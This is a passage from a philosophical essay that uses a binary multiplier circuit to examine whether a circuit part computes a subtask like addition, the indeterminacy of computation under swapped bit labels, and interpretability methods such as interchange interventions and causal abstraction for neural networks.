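Thinking of the row as an adder explains both results. Half adder A is in the twos column, so its carry is worth 4. The rest of the circuit adds everything else correctly, so the answer is 4 too small whenever A should have carried. This happens for the same four pairs of numbers that the misplaced OR gate affected.

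| Multiplication | Correct output | Output with the broken wire | Output wires that change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 001001 (9) | 000101 (5) | 2 | 4 |
| 3 × 7 or 7 × 3 | 010101 (21) | 010001 (17) | 1 | 4 |
| 7 × 7 | 110001 (49) | 101101 (45) | 3 | 4 |

A syntactic description predicts every output in the table. But the failures have something in common only when we read the outputs as numbers. As voltages, they look quite different, because the broken wire changes one output wire in some cases and two or three in others.

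A sceptic who interprets only the outer wires would notice that the error is always 4. Explaining why requires saying what number the missing carry represented, and the carry is a signal inside the circuit. I think this is the clearest benefit of interpreting the multiplier's inner wires.

By the same reasoning, the misplaced OR gate makes the answer 2 too large, because half adder A's sum bit, which is worth 2, is 1 when it should be 0. If the circuit had both faults, its answer to 7 × 7 would be 49 + 2 − 4 = 47. Tracing the voltages also gives 47.

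Faults also raise a problem for Cummins's account. With the broken wire, the first row gives the wrong sum for 8 of its 32 input patterns. Strictly speaking, the row no longer instantiates plus but perfectly instantiates some other function, so the account needs to explain why the result counts as an error.

Cummins can say that the row still adds approximately, since he allows representation to be a matter of degree. But the interpretation mapping alone isn't enough to distinguish a broken adder from a working device of some other kind. Calling 8 a wrong answer requires a standard, which functional analysis provides. If the circuit is to multiply by adding up partial products, its first row has to add, so a row that turns 3 and 7 into 8 fails at its subtask. This standard comes from the task of the whole circuit, which has that task because people built it to multiply.

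### Is "adder" a shorter description?

A sceptic can describe the first row by listing its gates, and there are only nine if the full adder uses the five-gate design. It is therefore unfair to compare "The first row adds" only with a 32-line truth table, which is much longer. The functional description is also longer than it looks, because a complete version has to say which wires make up each numeral, what each wire's place value is, and that a high voltage counts as 1.

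In larger circuits, the truth table becomes unmanageably long, but the gate list does not. In a multiplier of the same design for 32-bit numbers, the first row of adders has 63 input wires, so its truth table has more than nine billion billion lines. Its gate list has 154 entries. These are repetitive, so a much shorter rule can replace them: 30 full adders are in a line between two half adders, and each carry connects to the next adder. If gate diagrams replace the names "half adder" and "full adder", the rule doesn't mention the numbers that the wires represent.

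"Adder" is also a brief description only for people who already know how to add. Anyone else would need an explanation of addition, which might be longer than the list of nine gates. I don't think brevity matters much here. A good functional description is useful because of what we can infer from it, and a short description is useless if we can't infer anything from it.

### Is the subtask only a way of speaking?

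Someone could accept all this and still say that the row doesn't really add. On this view, people describe the row in terms of numbers because they like to think in numbers, just as they say that water "wants" to flow downhill. The proof and the account of the error are then convenient ways to think about voltages, and the subtask exists only in our description.

Ramsey thinks we can answer the common objections to his notions of representation by looking closely at how explanations of cognition use them. His remark that adding systems treat their inputs as symbols isn't enough by itself, because he introduces it with the words "we recognize that", and this critic holds that what we recognize comes from us. But looking at how explanations use subtasks suggests a better reply.

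An explanation by subtasks can be false. The memory chip with 64 stored products gives the same answers as the circuit, and people can interpret its inputs and outputs in the same way. But no part of the chip adds the first two partial products, so there is no carry to lose. The explanation fits only the circuit because the two devices are organized differently inside, and that difference doesn't depend on how people describe them. Talk of subtasks is therefore more than a convenient way to describe anything that multiplies.

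When the first row's output means 10, there isn't ten of anything in its wires. The number comes from the interpretation mapping, and we need it to explain why the second row's output is correct. The critic might compare the row to a planet, since astronomers use numbers to describe an orbit and nobody concludes that the planet represents numbers. But the astronomers' numbers measure distances and speeds that the planet has.

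This reply lets a critic ask why, if the number comes entirely from the mapping, we should use this mapping and not another one that fits the same voltages. The difference between the circuit and the memory chip shows that the circuit's organization is real, but not that only one interpretation fits it.

Ramsey faces a further problem, because he thinks that nothing is a representation unless something *uses* it as one. In his example, driftwood on an empty beach happens to form a map to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. Nobody inside the multiplier reads the first row's output. The second row receives that output and responds in a way that makes sense if the output stands for a number, but it is hard to say whether this amounts to using it *as* a number.

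Ramsey seems to feel this difficulty himself, since Tonneau reports that he later doubts whether input-output representations play a representational role or only appear to. Ramsey is more confident about a second kind of representation, which is part of a model that a system uses to solve problems, such as a map that a rat uses to find its way through a maze. He notes that many people would regard numerical computation as a simulation of arithmetic, in which case input-output representations might be a special case of the second kind.

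Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, accepts that an interpretation mapping gives a simple sense in which the adder's states carry information, but she wants to know what role assigning content plays in explaining the mind. Tonneau goes further and concludes that science would do better without any concept of inner representation. Even if he is right, we can still explain why the broken multiplier gives 45. That explanation requires the carry to be worth 4 under the mapping, but not to mean anything to the circuit.

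## Which function a part computes, and whether its signals have meaning

A missing carry makes the broken multiplier's answer 4 too low because engineers let a high voltage count as 1. They could have let a low voltage count as 1 instead, without changing any gates. The same wires would then have carried different numbers, and the circuit would have computed a different function.

### Swapping the labels

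An AND gate is the simplest case.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is the truth table of an AND gate, and the fourth is that of an OR gate. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, gives the same example with voltage ranges of 1–3 and 4–6 volts. Swapping the labels also changes which function an XOR gate computes. The gate outputs a high voltage when its inputs differ, so after the swap it outputs 1 when they are the same. One physical process therefore fits several mathematical functions, and its physical properties don't determine which one it computes. Philosophers call this the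 *indeterminacy of computation*.

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns a bit *x* into 1 − *x*. If several wires carry a number, the swap subtracts it from the largest number they can represent, so a three-bit number *x* becomes 7 − *x*. These rules are enough to work out how the swap affects the rest of the multiplier.

Start with a full adder. With high as 1, let its input bits be *x*, *y* and *z*, its carry *c* and its sum bit *s*. Then *x* + *y* + *z* = 2*c* + *s*. After the swap, the inputs add up to

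(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*) + (1 − *z*) = 3 − (*x* + *y* + *z*),

and the two output digits are worth

2(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*) = 3 − (2*c* + *s*).

These are equal, so the device is still a full adder, but every gate inside it has a new function. In the five-gate design, the AND gates now compute OR, the OR gate computes AND, and the XOR gates test whether their inputs are the same. These changes cancel out, which is unusual. Oron Shagrir (2018), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, mentions a proof by Fresco and colleagues that such changes have almost no chance of cancelling out in a system with five or more gates of this kind.

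A half adder has two inputs, so after the swap they add up to 2 − (*x* + *y*), while its output digits are worth 3 − (*x* + *y*). With low as 1, then, a half adder computes the sum of its inputs plus 1. This is because it behaves like a full adder whose third input always stays at a low voltage, which counts as 0 under one labeling and 1 under the other.

The first adder row has half adders in the places worth 1 and 4, so after the swap it computes *x* + *y* + 5. The second row has one half adder, in the lowest place, so it computes *x* + *y* + 1.

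For the whole multiplier, let *x* and *y* be the input numbers with low as 1. With high as 1, the same voltages stand for 7 − *x* and 7 − *y*. The circuit multiplies these, and reading the six output wires with low as 1 subtracts the product from 63. So the circuit computes

63 − (7 − *x*)(7 − *y*).

When all six inputs are at high voltage, for example, the input numbers are 0 and 0 instead of 7 and 7. The output wires settle at high, high, low, low, low, high, which now represents 001110, or 14. This matches the formula, which gives 63 − 49 = 14.

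We can explain by subtasks how the circuit computes this function, even though nobody would build a machine to compute it. The formula multiplies out to 14 + 7*x* + 7*y* − *xy*. The nine gates that used to form the partial products now compute OR. For each digit of *y*, they produce *x* if the digit is 0 and 7 if it is 1. After the usual shifts, these three numbers add up to 7*x* + 7*y* − *xy*. The remaining 14 comes from an extra 5 added by the first row, which counts as 10 because the row starts in the twos column, and an extra 1 added by the second row, which counts as 4.

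So the circuit has two decompositions that match part for part, and in one of them the first row doesn't simply add.

This problem differs from an older one described in Piccinini's *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), an argument by Hilary Putnam and Searle that any physical system performs any computation if we may pair its physical states with computational states however we like. Piccinini takes this as a reason to restrict the pairings. A theorem about neural networks raises a similar worry, because almost any algorithm can be mapped onto a network if the mapping has no limits. But ruling out contrived pairings doesn't rule out the swap, because each labeling is one short rule that we can fix before the circuit runs and that works for every input.

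### One sum, two readings

We can also change what a numeral stands for by changing its place values. Engineers do this to represent negative numbers. In *two's complement* notation, the leftmost place has a negative value. The places of a four-bit numeral have the values −8, 4, 2 and 1, so 1101 stands for −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. In unsigned notation, it stands for 13.

Suppose a four-bit adder receives 1101 and 0011:

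```
    1 1 0 1      13   or   −3
  + 0 0 1 1       3   or    3
  ---------
  1 0 0 0 0
```

The adder's four answer wires read 0000, and a fifth wire, for the last carry, reads 1. If the numerals are unsigned, the sum is 13 + 3 = 16, which is too large for four bits, so the 0 on the answer wires is wrong. Engineers call this an *overflow*. If the numerals are signed, the sum is −3 + 3 = 0, and the answer is right.

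For 0111 + 0001, by contrast, the answer wires carry 1000, which is correct as an unsigned sum (7 + 1 = 8) but wrong as a signed sum, because signed 1000 stands for −8.

The same adder works for both unsigned and two's complement notation because the two values of a four-bit numeral are either equal or 16 apart. If we ignore the final carry, the sum is correct up to a multiple of 16 in both notations. The adder does the same thing to the same voltages whichever notation we use, so whether it has made an error depends on how we interpret those voltages as numbers.

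### What settles the function

Shagrir thinks the function a part computes depends partly on what its voltages represent. *On Egan's Conception of Computation* gives the example of a gate whose output is high when at least one of its inputs is high. The inputs come from sensors on the left and right sides of an arm's grasping surface. In one setup, a high input represents pressure on that side, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. We would explain the arm's movement by saying the gate computes OR. In another setup, a *low* input represents pressure, and a low output represents pressure on both sides. We would then say the same gate computes AND.

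Shagrir accepts that the gate *implements* both functions, meaning that its physical states and their causal relations fit both, and that we can say so without mentioning content. He thinks content determines only which of these functions the system computes. He also accepts that if a system's internal states have no content, there is no fact about which function it computes.

The philosopher Mark Sprevak reaches a similar view by comparing different kinds of hardware. An AND gate could respond to the flow of water instead of voltage. According to Fresco, Sprevak thinks the water gate and the electrical gate compute the same function because their inputs and outputs represent the same things. He uses a very minimal notion of representation, on which even labeling a wire "0" gives it content.

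In *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, Dietrich argues from the way people work out what a machine does, using the example of someone testing an unfamiliar calculator. Typing "2 + 2" produces no sum, but "2 2 +" gives 4, and "1 2 + 3 + 4 +" gives 10. The investigator guesses that the calculator keeps its numbers in a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, and that "+" replaces the two newest numbers with their sum. This guess explains why the plus sign has to come last, and it treats the calculator's states as numbers at every step. Dietrich admits that the investigator must assume from the start that the calculator adds, and that people make this assumption because of what they use calculators for.

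Other philosophers think that a part's causal surroundings can settle its function without appeal to meaning. If an arm moves only when both inputs to a gate are high, it is natural to say that the gate computes AND. Similarly, a machine containing a four-bit adder might stop whenever the last carry is 1, which is the right test for overflow in unsigned numbers. Another might stop whenever the last two carries differ, which is the right test for signed numbers. We can tell from each machine's wiring which notation suits it.

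Piccinini relies on surroundings of this kind, but only those close to the system. In an animal, he thinks, they extend only to the sense receptors and muscle fibers. Shagrir objects with the example of a gate that has three voltage ranges. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. If we group medium with low, the gate computes AND. If we group medium with high, it computes OR. Connecting the gate to an arm doesn't settle which function it computes. The arm stays down for a low output, rises partway for medium and fully for high, so we would still have to decide whether rising partway counts as rising.

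Fresco suggests looking further outside the system, so that even things in the world can count as a computation's inputs and outputs. In what he calls a toy example, a brain subsystem receives a hunger signal and a visual signal and can send a command to seek food. He supposes that hopping mice do best if they search only when they are hungry *and* see something edible, while golden hamsters, which hoard food, search when either is true. So the subsystem computes AND in the mouse and OR in the hamster.

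The example doesn't quite show what Fresco needs it to show. If the same signals count as positive in both animals, their subsystems respond differently to the same inputs, and an investigator could discover this without looking outside the brain. Fresco replies that the visual signal's job is to respond to real seeds, not just to light that looks as if it came from seeds. That may be true, but it doesn't seem to affect whether the subsystem needs both signals or only one.

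Fresco's view is also hard to distinguish from Shagrir's. Fresco explains the job of the visual signal by borrowing from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state *represents* by its biological function, but he denies that his own view depends on content.

In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst argues that we can identify a computing system's digits without saying that they represent anything. This avoids the problem by leaving AND and OR out of the description. As Fresco explains the view, a computation consists of physical digits, the units that process them, and the relations between inputs and outputs. A gate's table of voltages then fully describes its computation, so the computation is not indeterminate.

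Fresco objects that this makes computations too specific. Two AND gates of the same model, in the same phone, have slightly different voltages, so they would perform different computations. Coelho Mollo tries to fix this by counting only the pattern of responses. A gate that uses 2–4 volts and 5–7 volts then performs the same computation as one that uses 1–3 and 4–6. A water gate with the same pattern does too. This answers Sprevak's question about what the gates have in common, and it does so without appealing to representation.

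But a pattern that leaves open which digit is which also seems to fit both AND gates and OR gates. Each gate outputs one of the two digits only when both inputs are that digit, which is the high voltage for an AND gate and the low voltage for an OR gate. When the gates are in the same circuit and share the same two voltages, we can tell that they differ, but we still can't tell from the pattern which of them computes AND. On this view, the first adder row performs a single computation, and "*x* + *y*" and "*x* + *y* + 5" are two ways of describing it with numbers.

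In practice, the multiplier's surroundings probably settle whether high counts as 1 or 0. If both inputs come from a key marked "7" and the display connected to the outputs shows "49", high counts as 1. But the marks on keys and displays are themselves numerals, which stand for numbers because people use them that way.

### Does "adder" attribute a meaning?

Piccinini would say that the row can be an adder even if its signals have no meaning. One of his examples is a circuit that adds two strings of four digits, and a footnote explains that "addition" here is an operation on strings of numerals, not on numbers. He identifies digits by how the mechanism treats them. The mechanism must normally respond the same way to digits of the same type and be able to respond differently to digits of different types. The order of the digits also matters, and so does timing, because a carry that arrives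 too late won't affect the answer.

We can state such an operation for the first row without mentioning the numbers that the digits might represent. We call the digits H and L, and treat a missing third digit in a column as L. If at least two of the three digits are H, we pass H to the next column, and otherwise we pass L. We write H below the column if exactly one or all three digits are H, and otherwise we write L. Someone could follow this rule without knowing whether H stands for 1, 0 or nothing.

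Swapping the labels on the voltages doesn't change the rule, but the rule gives no reason to call the operation "adding" instead of "adding and then adding 5 more". We call it "adding" because we already read H as 1.

Egan gives numbers a more central place. She holds that a mechanism is the kind of computing device it is because of the mathematical function it computes, and that its inputs and outputs represent the function's arguments and values. She calls what they represent *mathematical content*. In one of her examples, a theory of how people reach for objects, part of the brain finds the path from hand to target by subtracting one vector from another. A mariner who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie in relation to his home port could plot his course by the same subtraction.

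Egan treats content about the world differently. She imagines a visual mechanism on Earth whose states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism has states that vary with shadows, which help its owner see. Both mechanisms compute the same mathematical function, but a scientist would say that one represents edges and the other shadows. Egan calls such descriptions an *intentional gloss*, which helps people see how the mathematics explains the ability they are interested in. One shop might use the multiplier to work out how many bottles are in its crates, and another how many tiles cover a floor. Egan could say that the first row adds in both shops and that bottles and tiles belong to the gloss.

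The swapped labels are a problem for this account. Egan distinguishes content from its *vehicle*, the physical state or pattern that carries a representation. The vehicles in Shagrir's gate are the same whether it computes AND or OR. According to Shagrir, Egan dismisses deviant interpretations in her recent book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, because they explain nothing, but in his examples each interpretation explains an arm's movement. If Egan leaves the choice between interpretations out of the theory, mathematical content becomes a gloss as well. If she includes it, she has to say what determines it.

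Ramsey and Dietrich think that explaining a subtask requires content. In arguing for inner representations, Ramsey assumes that a part can add only if its inputs and outputs stand for numbers. This assumption is false if adding can be an operation on strings. If Egan is right, the assumption is true but shows only that the part's signals have mathematical content.

Dietrich says that nobody can understand a machine as adding 1 and 2 without taking some of its states to represent 1 and 2. He calls this an epistemological argument, since it concerns what people must do to understand the machine. He also tries to show that symbols can have meaning for the machine itself. When a Lisp program adds 1 to *x*, it has to look up the value of *x*, whereas the adder row has no variables to look up. If the program finds the expression "6", Dietrich argues, then *x* denotes that expression for the machine.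 But he grants that *x* means something different to us, since we usually take it to represent the number six.

Piccinini and Egan may disagree less than they appear to. The numbers matter in the multiplier only for their order and how they add and multiply. If binary numerals behave the same way under the string operations, saying that the signals have mathematical content adds little to saying that they have this structure. It does add something if we care which number a signal stands for, as we do when we ask whether 1101 is 13 or −3.

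### Explaining a computation and individuating it

To *individuate* a computation is to say what makes it that computation and not another. Shagrir and Sprevak make claims about individuation, whereas the case for calling the row an adder is about explanation. What individuates the row's computation could differ from what explains the row.

Calzavarini and Paternoster (2022), in *The semantic view of computation and the argument from the cognitive science practice*, examine an argument for individuating computations by their content. Cognitive scientists describe computations by their content, for instance when they say that the visual system works out an object's shape from its shading. According to the argument, if they need these descriptions to explain what people can do, then content individuates those computations.

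Piccinini and Egan reject this step. According to Piccinini, scientists often use different properties to identify a cause and to identify what it explains. Egan accepts that psychologists need content to connect a computation with an ability such as sight, but argues that visual content can't be essential to the computation, because the same computation could help an animal hear if it were in another part of the brain. Conversely, Calzavarini and Paternoster add, two visual systems could find the same edges by computing different mathematical functions.

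Michael Rescorla, who defends the semantic view for much of cognitive science, replies that "individuation serves explanation". We sort things into kinds to explain what they do, so if the best explanations sort computations by content, that is a good reason to individuate them that way. Calzavarini and Paternoster find this reply credible within cognitive science. They conclude that content may help individuate computations there alongside formal properties, but they don't think content takes priority.

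The proof and the diagnosis of the broken wire give us reasons to describe the row as an adder, but they don't show that it would be performing a different computation if its voltages stood for other numbers, or for none. Dewhurst could accept the whole explanation and say that it describes, in terms of numbers, a computation that consists only of physical digits and their relations. The functional description explains why the circuit multiplies whether or not that view is correct.

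### Abstraction or meaning

Calling the row an adder leaves out details, such as which gates it contains and how the carries travel through it, and also assigns numbers to its signals. The benefits of this functional description seem to come mostly from leaving out details while keeping the structure of arithmetic.

The proof that the circuit multiplies relies on the fact that both rows add and on a few laws of arithmetic. We could define adding and multiplying binary numerals as operations on strings of marks, show that these operations obey the same laws, and prove that the output is always the string that the multiplication rule produces. This would be tedious, but the strings wouldn't have to stand for anything. The proof would still treat each row as a single unit that obeys the laws of addition, however it works inside.

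The proof doesn't determine which numbers to assign to the wires, either. Under a different assignment, an equally good proof shows that the circuit computes 63 − (7 − *x*)(7 − *y*). We can also read the outer wires with high as 1 and the inner wires with low as 1. The circuit as a whole then multiplies, but its first row computes *x* + *y* + 5. This reading is clumsy because it needs two rules for the wires and extra terms that cancel out later. So even if we know that the whole circuit multiplies, we still rely on simplicity when we say that its first row just adds.

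We do need meaning if we ask why the answer is the number of bottles in 7 crates of 7. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, argues that computations explain tasks like this because mathematical relations between the signals match those between the things they represent. Here, the output relates to the inputs in the same way as the number of bottles relates to the number of crates and the number in each crate.

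Someone can replace a part without assigning meanings to its signals. Suppose a supplier sells half adders for circuits in which low counts as 1, and someone puts them in our multiplier. Each adds an extra 1. With all three half adders replaced, every answer is 14 too large, so 7 × 7 comes out as 63. The buyer needed to know more than the name "half adder", but a table of the part's input and output voltages would have been enough. Full adders from the same supplier would have worked, because a full adder's voltage table is the same whether high or low counts as 1.

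A binary adder and a decimal adder have less in common, but we can still compare them without saying what their numerals mean. A clerk could list the numerals of both notations side by side in counting order, pairing 0 with 0, 1 with 1, 2 with 10, 3 with 11 and so on, and use the list to check that the two adders always give matching answers. This comparison doesn't depend on the hardware or the notation. It requires only that the numerals in both notations have the same kind of order and that adding works the same way in both.

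Diagnosing a fault is more complicated, because when the carry from half adder A never arrives, the errors form a pattern only if we read the outputs as numbers. If a high voltage means 1, each wrong answer is 4 too small, and if a low voltage means 1, each is 4 too large. The error is 4 either way, so to see the pattern we need to know the place value of the missing carry, but not whether a high voltage means 1 or 0.

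We also need a standard for calling an answer wrong. Dietrich thinks this requires interpretation. If a telephone receiver produced the sound of "goodbye" whenever it received the signal for "hello", he says, we could recognize the mistake only if we had interpreted both the signal and the sound. Piccinini disagrees. In his terms, a machine *miscomputes* if its output for an input differs from the value of the function it is computing. A machine for sorting strings can put them in the wrong order even if the strings mean nothing.

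Piccinini seems right about the broken wire. The circuit's designers could have listed the correct output string for every input, and an inspector could find the fault by comparing the circuit's output strings with that list. His standard is less help with 1101 + 0011. The four-bit adder outputs 0000, as its designers intended. If a warehouse uses the adder to count its stock, and 3 crates arrive when it has 13, its records will wrongly show 0 crates. If a thermometer uses the same adder, and the temperature rises by 3 degrees from −3, it will correctly show 0.

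If a machine tests for overflow, its wiring might determine which sum is wrong. In a machine without such a test, the voltages and the rule for strings are the same in both cases. To explain why the warehouse's sum is wrong and the thermometer's isn't, we have to say what the numerals stand for, or at least, as Fresco might prefer, what job the adder has outside the machine.

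## Testing whether a part performs a subtask

The engineers who built the multiplier know that its first row adds, because they put an adder there. The people who train a neural network don't decide what any inner part will do. A network consists of simple units called *neurons*, and each neuron outputs a number, its *activation*, that depends on the activations it receives from other neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network as a whole gives good answers. Someone who suspects that a part of a network adds therefore needs an experiment to check. The multiplier is a good place to try the experiment first, because we already know what its first row does.

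### Moving a sum from one run to another

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. The multiplier's gate list is a causal model whose variables are voltages. The claim that the circuit multiplies by adding up partial products is a much smaller causal model. Its inputs are the two numbers being multiplied. Three variables hold the partial products, a fourth holds the sum of the first two products, and the output is that sum plus the third.

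Ordinary runs can't show that the multiplier works this way, because the memory chip that stores all 64 products gives the same answers without ever forming the sum of two partial products. A researcher has to interfere with the two devices to tell them apart. An *interchange intervention* sets an internal variable to the value it takes on another input, lets everything that depends on it run as usual, and observes the output. Suppose the multiplier is computing 7 × 7, and the researcher replaces the sum of its first two partial products with the sum from 6 × 5.

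| | 7 × 7 | 6 × 5 | 7 × 7 with the sum from 6 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two partial products | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Third partial product | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| Output | 49 | 30 | 34 |

If the small causal model is right, the output must be 6 + 28 = 34.

The four output wires of the first adder row carry the sum, together with the wire that takes a0b0 straight to the output. These five wires carry 10101, or 21, during 7 × 7, and 00110, or 6, during 6 × 5. The researcher holds them at 00110 while both inputs remain at 7. The second adder row then receives 001 from the first row and 111 from the third partial product, and it produces 1000. The last two digits, 10, come directly from the held wires, so the output is 100010, or 34.

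This is good evidence because 34 isn't the product of any two numbers from 0 to 7, so the circuit never outputs it in an ordinary run and the memory chip has no entry for it. The choice of wires also matters, because if the researcher replaced only the first row's four outputs, the lowest digit would still be the 1 from 7 × 7 and the answer would be 35.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a similar example, a network that adds three digits. If the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third to the result, some group of neurons should carry the sum of the first two. When the input is 1, 2, 3 and the researcher gives those neurons the activations they have for 4, 5, 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The researcher doesn't know in advance which neurons to choose, so finding them is part of the experiment.

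An older method, *probing*, trains a second model to read a value from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues object that a probe can find information that plays no part in producing the output. If someone soldered extra wires to the first row's outputs and left the other ends loose, a probe could read the sum from them, but changing their voltages would not affect the answer.

They also tried interchange interventions on two trained networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One network was right on 88 percent of a difficult set of test sentences, and the other on 46 percent. The more accurate network partly matched the causal model that had generated the correct answers, while the other showed no such structure.

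### Intervening and translating

One correct prediction might be luck. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the full requirement using two translations. One, τ, turns states of the detailed system into states of the simpler model. The other, ω, turns interventions on the system into interventions on the model. For every permitted intervention *i*, the following must hold:

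τ(the system's state after *i*) = the model's state after ω(*i*).

The left-hand side is the result of intervening on the circuit, letting it run, and translating its final voltages into numbers. The right-hand side is the result of translating the intervention into numbers and performing it on the model. In the example, the circuit ends with the voltages for 100010, which translate to 34. Setting the model's sum to 6 and adding 28 also gives 34. If the two sides always agree, the simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of the system.

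Causal abstraction extends the earlier test for an adder to variables in the middle of a system. It has the same limitation, because a different causal model passes every test if a low voltage counts as 1.

The gate list also passes the test, because any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The test therefore gives a sceptic no reason to abandon the syntactic description, but it does rule out the objection that the functional description fits only the outer wires.

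Researchers usually check only the output, for a sample of runs, and report the percentage of correct predictions. This percentage is called *interchange intervention accuracy*, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. For the multiplier with the broken carry wire, it is about 94 percent over all possible combinations. There are 64 runs that could supply the sum and 64 that could receive it, which makes 4,096 combinations. The sum is wrong only if it comes from 3 × 3, 3 × 7, 7 × 3 or 7 × 7, so 3,840 of the predictions are correct. This score alone doesn't show whether the first row is an adder with one fault or another kind of device whose output usually matches an adder's.

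### Input pairs that never occur

The intervention that produced 34 overrides the first adder row's output, so it tests what the rest of the circuit does with the sum but not how the row produces it. The only evidence about the row itself comes from ordinary runs, which supply only 17 of its 32 possible input pairs. If a memory holding the correct sums for only those 17 pairs took the row's place, all 4,096 replacements of the sum would still give the predicted output.

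To expose such a memory, the researcher has to replace the row's *inputs*. The row receives two bits from the first partial product and three from the second. Across all the runs, the two-bit group takes all four possible values and the three-bit group takes all eight, so the researcher can give the row all 4 × 8 = 32 pairs by taking each group from a different run.

For example, the two-bit group stands for 3 during 7 × 7. The researcher leaves it unchanged and sets the three-bit group to 4, its value during 4 × 2. If the row adds, it will output 7. The partial products are now worth 7, 8 and 28, so the circuit should output 43. If the row is a memory that holds 0 for this pair, the circuit will output 29.

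Interchange interventions can't set a variable to an arbitrary value. For instance, no ordinary run makes the sum of the first two partial products 13, so no single replacement can either. A researcher would have to combine a first partial product of 7 with a second one of 6, then move the resulting sum to another run. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a weaker form of abstraction that requires agreement only for interchange interventions. This weaker requirement is reasonable for a neural network, because the network's response to activations it never produces may reveal little about how it normally works. But even interchange interventions combine activations that no single input produces together. These combinations expose the false adder in the multiplier, though in a neural network they can also mislead researchers.

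### Variables spread across neurons

Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after we redescribe the system using different variables. They call this principle "No Computation without Abstraction". Their main example, the *hierarchical equality task*, shows why different variables can be needed.

In this task, a person or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is no. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons haven't succeeded. One natural algorithm tests whether the first pair matches, tests whether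 the second pair matches, and compares the two results.

A hand-built network can carry out this algorithm. It has four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Two neurons in its first layer compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Their activations add up to 0 if the first pair matches and to 1 if it doesn't. Call this total *d*₁. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, giving *d*₂. The later layers then compute

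max(0, |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂)),

and an output of 0 means yes.

| First pair | Second pair | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

(The term with 0.99 matters only if the inputs can be numbers other than 0 and 1. It lets a difference of 1 and a difference of 3 count as the same relation.)

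If only the first pair matches, the answer is no. If a researcher then gives the first two neurons the activations they have when the first pair differs, the output changes to 0, which means yes, as the algorithm predicts. In this network, a particular pair of neurons carries the value of each inner variable, much as particular wires do in the multiplier.

In trained networks, a subtask rarely has its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no group of neurons in the middle layers corresponded to the algorithm's variables. They found the variables only after rotating a layer's activations.

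An example with two neurons shows why a rotation can help. Suppose a network uses two quantities, *u* and *v*, but one neuron holds *u* + *v* and the other holds *u* − *v*. In the first run, *u* is 2 and *v* is 1, so the activations are 3 and 1. In the second run, *u* is 5 and *v* is 4, so the activations are 9 and 1. If a researcher wants to copy only *u* from the second run into the first, the result should be *u* = 5 and *v* = 1, which requires activations of 6 and 4. Copying a single neuron can't produce these, because copying the first changes both *u* and *v*, and copying the second changes nothing. The researcher has to treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point, rotate the axes by 45 degrees, replace the new coordinate that corresponds to *u*, and rotate the axes back.

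A real layer may have thousands of neurons, and nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. *Distributed alignment search* finds one by training. It performs many interchange interventions along the rotated axes and repeatedly adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions, while the network's own connections stay fixed. If the search succeeds, the "part" that performs a subtask is one or a few directions in the space of possible activations, and every neuron in the layer may contribute to it.

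This procedure also weakens the evidence, because it searches for whatever rotation makes the predictions come true. In the multiplier, the researcher chose the wires before testing the prediction.

### A mapping for every algorithm

Philosophers know this danger from *triviality arguments*, such as Putnam and Searle's argument that any physical system performs any computation under some pairing of states. For example, someone could pair the successive states of a rock warming in the sun with the multiplier's states during 7 × 7 and claim that the rock has multiplied.

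The usual reply is to set stricter requirements for the mapping. The rock's warming doesn't depend on any inputs, so nothing about the rock determines what it would have done with 6 × 5. The philosopher David Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts, with causal relations that match those in the computation. Causal abstraction makes these requirements precise, so it seemed to solve the problem.

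Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that these demands aren't enough. If researchers may use any one-to-one mapping, however complicated, then any suitable algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. This form of abstraction requires agreement only for interventions with values that some run can produce. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

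- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as one could with sentences or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

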